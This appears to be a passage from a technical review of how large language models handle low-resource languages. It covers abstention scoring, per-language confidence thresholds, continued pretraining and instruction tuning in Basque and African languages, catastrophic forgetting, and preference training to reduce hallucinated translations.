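The answer can still depart from the document, as the Icelandic tests suggested even for a 70-billion-parameter model. It can also switch to the document's language, as Llama 3 8B's answers to Chinese questions did. Web search also did not close the gap between English and Spanish in the election study.

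Retrieval does not always improve on a direct answer. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that in Telugu and Bengali, answering without documents often did nearly as well as the best option. In Korean and Thai, where direct answers were also poor, retrieval brought substantial gains. Developers therefore have to measure whether the system finds the right documents in each language, as well as whether the final answers are correct.

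### Declining to answer

A model that cannot find the answer could decline to give one. Feng and colleagues tested abstention methods developed for English and found that they worked less well in low-resource languages. They proposed a method that uses feedback in related languages:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes feedback on that answer in three languages related to that of the question, such as other South Asian languages for a question in Bengali.
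3. It reads the feedback and judges whether the answer is true. If it judges the answer false, it abstains.

The researchers scored each method by abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The table gives averages for academic questions in Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada.

| Language of the feedback | Aya-13B | GPT-4 |
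|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| English | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Three random languages | 58.3% | 63.1% |
| Three related languages | 63.5% | 67.8% |

Related languages gave the best results for both models. But abstain accuracy has a serious weakness in low-resource languages. A model that can correctly answer only 30% of the questions can score 70% by abstaining on all of them, though it would then be useless.

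Later results in *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) suggest that something like this happens. With the method that asks a model to state its confidence, GPT-4o scored 20.5% in Italian and 53.1% in Kannada. If GPT-4o declined nearly every question, its score would be close to its error rate, which would naturally be higher in Kannada. GPT-4o is unlikely to judge its own knowledge so much better in Kannada than in Italian.

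To stop bad feedback from misleading the model, Sun and colleagues collected several verdicts from it without feedback and several with feedback. Their method uses the feedback only if it changes the verdicts by more than the original verdicts differed from a 50/50 split. For GPT-4o, overall abstain accuracy rose from 72.5% with the earlier feedback method to 73.8% on academic questions, and from 73.0% to 75.4% on common-sense questions. The gain in Telugu was larger, from 60.5% to 66.0% on academic questions. However, the method can still use wrong feedback if it influences the model enough.

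*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) compares a model's answers across languages. A program translates the question into six other languages, asks the model in each, and translates the answers back. It chooses the answer most similar to the others and abstains if the answers agree too little. Duwal reports a 71.2% improvement in Bengali and a 24.6% loss in Yoruba, and attributes the loss to poor translation.

The Bengali figure, a relative gain from 0.245 to 0.420, needs caution because the two numbers measure different things. The first is ordinary accuracy. The second is abstain accuracy multiplied by coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. Suppose a model answers 50 of 200 questions correctly, for an accuracy of 0.25, and a program then withholds 40 answers at random. On average, it would keep 40 right answers and withhold 30 wrong ones. These 70 correct decisions out of 200 give an abstain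 accuracy of 0.35. Multiplying that by the coverage of 0.80 gives 0.28, which is higher than the original accuracy even though the answers were withheld at random. Random abstention cannot explain the whole rise to 0.420. But all five models had scored below 25% in Bengali before the change, worse than guessing among four options, which suggests that the scoring program had rejected many correct answers.

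It is clearer to report coverage and the error rate among the system's answers separately. Yao and colleagues did this for a common design, in which software acts on an answer if its probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise passes the request to a person. They used 1,000 requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. For a request for the time, gpt-6-luna identified the purpose correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English speaker would have received an automatic reply.

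The table shows coverage over all 1,000 requests. The last two columns give the figures after GPT-5.4 mini had translated the requests into English.

| Model | English | Swahili | Javanese | Swahili, translated | Javanese, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% | 58% | 57% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 72% | 73% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% | 76% | 76% |

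Without translation, coverage was lower than in English in all 50 other languages. In every language, at most 8.2% of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong, so the error rate alone would have made the system look fair. In Swahili, gpt-6-luna had the right answer but passed the request to a person in 32% of all cases, compared with 22% in English. If nobody is available to take these requests, the people who sent them get no answer.

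Translation almost closed the gap, but some of the additional answers were wrong. For gpt-6-luna in Swahili, the error rate among automatic answers rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. Per 1,000 requests, correct automatic answers would increase from about 340 to 540, and wrong ones from about 21 to 41. Some languages gained less than others. Khmer had the lowest coverage after translation for all three models, at 45% to 60%.

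Yao and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each language, which could be lower where coverage was low. They chose each threshold so that about 5% of the automatic answers would be wrong. English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages, and 7 to 14 points above it after translation. On new requests, about half of the thresholds allowed more than 5% errors.

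A stricter statistical test can guard against this, but it needs more labelled data. With 300 labelled requests per language, a threshold passed the test in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model and 55% for Perplexity's. For gpt-6-luna, one passed in only 18% of trials, even with 500 requests. Collecting a few hundred labelled requests is feasible in Swahili or Yoruba, but would be much harder in a language with few literate speakers who have time to label them.

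## Experiments with further training

Developers who can retrain a model can also use further training to teach it new words and facts. Training on text in a low-resource language has brought large gains in translation and smaller, less consistent gains in factual knowledge. Such training can also make a model worse at following instructions and at the languages it already handled. Few researchers have counted hallucinations before and after training. Two studies that did so report large reductions, but one covered only translation, mostly into languages with plenty of text, and the other only questions about Singapore.

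### What each stage needs

Developers can add training at any of the three stages in which they build a model:

- Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on text in the new language. *AfriqueLLM* used 26 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. It had 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili but only 92 million of Tswana, so it repeated the smaller collections up to five times.
- For instruction tuning, native speakers can write the requests and answers, but few languages have large sets. Translated pairs can contain translation errors, and a model that generates pairs may write the language badly.
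- Preference training needs two answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) warns that people may prefer a fluent wrong answer. Its method swaps such pairs round before training, which requires someone or something to check the facts. Fluent checkers are scarce in small languages, and detectors are less reliable there.

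Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, trained OLMo 2 7B on different amounts of Igbo text, using a method explained below. Translation into Igbo improved from 23.0 to 28.9 on the chrF++ scale with 20 million tokens, and to 37.1 with 200 million. Accuracy on academic questions rose from 32.3% to 35.2% with the smaller amount and to 37.1% with the larger, when guessing would score about 25%. Fongbe has far less than 20 million tokens of running text.

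### The Basque study

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, compared combinations of these stages in Basque. They started from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, which had no instruction tuning; the base model after continued pretraining on Basque; and Meta's instruction-tuned model. They then tried every combination of three kinds of training data:

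- 4.3 million Basque documents, or about 3.5 billion tokens
- instructions and answers in English
- instructions and answers in Basque

Three models and eight combinations of data give 24 possibilities. Leaving out redundant ones gave 18 models, including Meta's original.

No large set of Basque instructions existed, so the researchers had Llama generate English ones. They gave it only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it generated a plausible request and an answer. The version of Llama trained on Basque then translated these exchanges into Basque.

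The researchers ran 27 tests in Basque, English and Spanish, and organised a two-week public comparison. Basque speakers typed requests, saw answers from two models, and chose which had better content and which had better Basque, or declared a tie. When the two choices conflicted, they picked an overall winner. About 1,680 people, most of them with high or native proficiency, made 12,890 comparisons. Prizes for activity attracted some dishonest participants, whom the researchers tried to identify and ban.

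They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

score = 1000 + 400θ

By this formula, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 56% of comparisons. The table gives average accuracy on nine Basque tests and the scores from the public comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Content | Quality of Basque | Overall |
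|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 50.8% | 766 | 783 | 722 |
| + Basque text and English instructions | 62.3% | 1031 | 1036 | 1038 |
| + Basque text and Basque instructions | 61.5% | 1045 | 1034 | 1050 |
| + Basque text and both | 62.4% | 1047 | 1038 | 1050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 68.1% | not compared | not compared | not compared |
| + Basque text and English instructions | 77.5% | 1127 | 1083 | 1141 |
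| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.5% | 1150 | 1082 | 1153 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 1183 | 1093 | 1188 |

Training on Basque text made the largest difference, raising accuracy by up to 12 points and human evaluation scores by more than 300 in models with no other Basque in their training. Adapting Meta's instruction-tuned model worked better than teaching a base model to follow instructions, even though Meta's tuning was mostly in other languages. Teaching Basque before instructions had no advantage over teaching both at once.

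Training on instructions as well as Basque text raised scores from human evaluators by nearly 100 points but hardly changed test accuracy. The language of the instructions made little difference, although using both languages gave the most consistent results. This approach may therefore help languages that have no instruction data, provided they have enough ordinary text.

Factual accuracy improved mostly on local subjects. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about the Basque Country rose from 53.5% to 77.7%, above GPT-4o's 74.8%. On global subjects it rose only from 83.5% to 87.4%. This fits the earlier Persian experiment, in which a model needed text about a particular fact to learn it.

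In the public comparison, the adapted 70-billion-parameter model matched the commercial models in the quality of its Basque but trailed GPT-4o on content. Nobody counted false statements, and a participant could have preferred a well-written answer with an invented date, so the human scores don't show whether training reduced hallucination.

### Better test scores, worse tutoring

*AfriqueLLM* reports even larger gains from continued pretraining in African languages. The table shows few-shot scores before and after training, averaged over the languages in the training data. The first column covers seven tasks, including the two shown separately.

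| Model | All seven tasks | Translation | Academic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 → 49.4 | 26.7 → 63.6 | 32.3 → 36.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 → 58.8 | 44.1 → 65.0 | 48.8 → 49.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 62.2 | 36.6 → 46.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 → 63.6 | 23.8 → 63.8 | 39.7 → 52.2 |

Translation accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, Gemma's average rose only from 56.6 to 57.8. Qwen improved broadly, although it started with little support for African languages.

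The mix of training data also affected performance. Training Gemma 3 12B on web text alone lowered its mathematics score slightly, from 24.1 to 23.8. Adding computer code, mathematics and 324 million tokens of text translated by GPT-4.1 raised the score to 30.9.

The gains rarely extended to languages outside the training data. After training on 20 languages, Qwen 3.5 4B averaged 32.0 in five others, including Ewe and Wolof, compared with 32.3 before. When the researchers added text in 30 more languages, including these five, the average rose to 48.6. Training on Yoruba is therefore a poor substitute for training on Ewe, or presumably on Fongbe, which is related to Ewe.

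*AFRILANGTUTOR* tested four of these adapted models zero-shot as tutors for English speakers learning ten African languages. GPT-5.2 scored their answers for following the request, completeness, accuracy and naturalness. The adapted models averaged between 32 and 41 out of 100. The unadapted Gemma 3 12B scored 59.9, while its adapted version scored 32.3. Even an unadapted Llama with 1 billion parameters scored 50.7.

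The researchers offer two explanations. The adapted models' training included code, mathematics and synthetic text, which have little to do with teaching. It also concentrated on African languages, whereas the tutoring was in English.

A third explanation, that the *AfriqueLLM* models lacked instruction tuning, seems more likely. *AFRILANGTUTOR* describes all the models as instruction-tuned, but *AfriqueLLM* states that its own were not, which is why it tested them with worked examples. Unless someone tuned them afterwards, the tutoring test compared models trained to answer requests with models trained only to continue text. A model can translate Yoruba well when given five examples and still respond badly to a learner's question. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that learning African languages made the models worse tutors.

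The same researchers then trained their own tutors from Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They collected about 195,000 dictionary entries, had native speakers check them, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn them into lessons. For preference training, Gemini wrote the good answers and smaller models wrote the bad ones. Preference training alone raised Gemma's chrF++ score from 26.8 to 28.1, instruction tuning alone to 34.0, and both together to 35.9. The researchers conclude that preference training cannot replace knowledge of a language, because it teaches a model to choose between answers it can already produce.

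GPT-5.2's scores for Llama also rose from 58.5 to 69.9, and its scores for Gemma rose from 59.9 to 65.9. Some of this gain may come from imitating the lessons, since the test came from the same generated collection. Grounding lessons in a dictionary is a plausible way to prevent invented words, but the project did not measure hallucination rates.

### Loss of earlier abilities

Training on new text can overwrite what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models separately on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. When they updated all the parameters, performance on English chat and instruction-following tests fell by 34% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 32% for the 13-billion one. Plain web text contains no exchanges between a user and an assistant, so training on it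 does not teach a model to follow instructions.

Their remedy protects the most important parameters:

1. They run 500 English examples through the model and score each parameter by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals it receives.
2. They add up the scores for each column of parameters, which handles one input feature.
3. They freeze the top-scoring half of the columns and train the rest on the new language.

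This reduced the losses to 6% and 5%. Translation into the new languages was as good as after full training, at 31.0 compared with 30.7 for the smaller model. Freezing columns at random was much less effective, with losses of 18% and 16%.

The protected model also mixed languages in only 1.0% of its replies to English requests, compared with 6.4% and 16.9% for two other methods. A model trained on Igbo with one of these methods answered an English question about caring for a wooden table in a mixture of English and Igbo. Training that directly targets the output language, such as the token-level method described earlier, addresses language mixing but not the other losses.

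Forgetting affected the other projects too. The training data in *AfriqueLLM* included English and French, but average scores in those languages still fell, by 10.2% for the Llama model and 1.6% for Qwen 3 8B. Sainz and colleagues found that their adapted instruction-tuned models lost accuracy in English and Spanish as they gained it in Basque.

Further training may also weaken a model's safety training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's rate of unsafe answers to unsafe Basque requests rose from 8% to 24%, partly because the original model had often understood too little to give a harmful answer. The 70-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 20% to 4%. All these percentages are multiples of four, so the test may have included as few as 25 requests.

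Further training can make a model worse. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (Toukmaji and Flanigan, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2 in Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai. Giving the original models worked examples, or translating the task into English, beat three kinds of further training in nearly all cases. Further training also made the models more likely to give answers outside the permitted labels. These models are old and mainly English, and newer training methods preserve earlier abilities better, but the result is still a good reason to compare a further-trained model with the original model given a translated prompt before deploying it.

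Instruction tuning can make a model worse at low-resource languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared base models with their further-trained versions in six model families. The base models scored higher on linguistic accuracy, especially in languages with fewer resources. Sainz and colleagues nevertheless got better assistants by starting from an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model, probably because training on additional Basque text made up for any such weakness.

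### Training against false answers

Training can reward guessing, so a more accurate model does not necessarily hallucinate less. Fluency is an even less reliable sign of how often a model hallucinates. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) tested eight models and found that their answers in Kazakh and Mongolian were 14 to 17 points less accurate than in English, although they remained fluent on the surface.

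Hallucination can also rise sharply between stages of training. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) tracked hallucination in Llama 3.2 1B while adapting it to English and Hindi. The measured rate rose from 13.5% to 66.5% after the multilingual stage, then fell to 0.9% after the next stage. That later stage taught other models to cite their sources, but Llama 3.2 1B scored zero for citations in English. It had apparently learned to avoid unsupported statements without learning to cite its sources.

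In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B about Singaporean culture only in English, then asked them 500 questions about it in Chinese, Malay and Tamil and had language experts check the answers. The training method first uses continued pretraining to bring the model's internal representations of a text and its translation closer together, starting with single sentences and moving on to paragraphs. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to reason and answer in English before translating the answer into the user's language.

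The table shows the share of answers without hallucination, with Gemma first and Llama second.

| Training | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 9% / 4% | 16% / 18% | 1% / 2% |
| Ordinary tuning plus retrieved documents | 53% / 58% | 50% / 52% | 30% / 31% |
| Reasoning in English | 48% / 50% | 55% / 41% | 38% / 43% |
| Reasoning in English plus aligned representations | 71% / 74% | 66% / 63% | 60% / 55% |

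Both parts helped, and in Tamil the full method achieved nearly double the share achieved with retrieved documents. The experts also failed incomplete answers, so the very low starting figures do not mean that 99% of the Tamil answers were invented. The paper claims a reduction in hallucination of up to 62%, but this figure matches the rise of 62 percentage points for Gemma in Chinese, not a relative fall in hallucination. The study is good evidence that training can carry facts from English into Tamil, but it provides little evidence about facts that appear only in Tamil sources.

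### Preference training for translation

In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) targeted hallucination directly in ALMA-7B-R, a version of Llama 2 specialised in translation.

1. The model translated 2 to 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages.
2. A detector compared each translation with its source and flagged those with very different meanings.
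3. For each flagged sentence, the model produced 40 new translations, and a program chose the one closest in meaning to the source.
4. The researchers trained the model to prefer the new translation to the hallucinated one.

The method needs no human labels and no existing text in the target language, but it needs a detector that works in that language and a model that can produce at least one acceptable translation. Both may be missing for Fongbe. The method also needs very many sentences, because hallucinations are rare.

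Leaving out a scaling term, the training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β log [P(good) / P(hallucinated)]) − log P(good)

P is the probability that the model gives to a translation, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first part rewards a higher ratio of the good translation's probability to the other's. Suppose these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, a ratio of 2. If training lowers them to 0.002 and 0.0001, the ratio rises to 20, although the good translation is now only a tenth as likely. The second part guards against this by rewarding a higher probability for the good translation.

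The researchers found that both parts were necessary. The first alone raised the hallucination rate from 0.127% of sentences to 3.556%, with nearly all of the increase coming from Russian. The second alone lowered the rate to 0.078%, and using both lowered it to 0.005%.

The final model also trained on general examples of better and worse translations. The table shows how many hallucinations the detector found when the models translated about 470,000 new sentences into each language.

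| Target language | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2,192 | 80 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 35 |
| Russian | 196 | 0 |
| Czech | 179 | 4 |
| German | 39 | 1 |

The average rate fell by 96%, and a general quality score hardly changed, from 81.8 to 81.6. In Spanish, French and Italian, which were absent from this training, the rate fell by 89%, from 0.273% to 0.030%. These are high-resource languages, so the result doesn't show that the benefit reaches unseen low-resource languages.

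The reliability of these results depends largely on the detector, which both selected the training examples and measured the outcome. Native speakers confirmed serious errors in 97% of the Chinese translations it had flagged and 87% of the German ones, and a separate check for repeated phrases also showed an improvement. The training removed most of the worst failures but a smaller share of the subtler ones. With a looser threshold that also counted milder errors, the average reduction was 75%, and in Icelandic it was 65%.

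### Errors in generated training data

Projects with little human-written data often train on other models' output, and the new model can learn the mistakes in that output. When Sainz and colleagues checked a sample of their Basque instructions, they found that "Translate this sentence to English" had become "Translate this sentence to Basque". That example was still usable, but a false date or an invented word would be harder to notice. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can memorise false statements they generate during training. The finding isn't specific to low-resource languages, but those languages may have few speakers available to remove such statements.

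Filtering training data can reduce the problem. In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) trained small translation models for 19 African languages, partly on text translated by NLLB-3.3B. Training on that system's output is risky, since Tang and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.7% of its translations into the five languages they studied. Gritta and colleagues scored each sentence pair with three automatic quality measures and discarded the worst. Filtering existing public data cut it from 44.9 billion tokens to 1.8 billion with no loss of translation quality.

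Filtering the generated data improved one score by 4.3% compared with random selection, but the filter also used the measure behind that score. The gain on chrF++, which the filter did not use, was only 0.7%.

Another option is to train on several translations of each sentence instead of one, so that a single bad translation has less influence. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found fewer hallucinations with this approach in most language pairs.

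### Specialised and general models

Small specialised models can beat much larger general ones at translation. Gritta and colleagues report that a model with 0.8 billion parameters outperformed the open-weight TranslateGemma 27B and Qwen3.5 122B in African languages. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) also found that specialised systems usually scored highest, though the largest general models came close.

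Specialised training for translation helps only if it includes the language being translated. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), general models beat translation models whose training had concentrated on other languages. One of the translation models could barely produce meaningful text in any language except English.

Commercial general models are improving quickly. *M-GATE* (2026) reports translation scores in low-resource languages of about 0.33 for the earliest models it tested and 0.74 for the best recent ones, compared with an average of 0.85 for well-resourced languages. In *Nsanku*'s tests of Ghanaian languages, the three commercial models outperformed all the others.

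Neither frontier models nor models with further training have performed best in every case, as the 2026 pandemic translation test showed. For general questions in a language such as Yoruba, a current frontier model is probably the better starting point, given its high scores on academic tests. Further training makes more sense for local knowledge, for translation on cheap devices, and for languages that the large models still handle badly, although those languages usually have the least text to train on.
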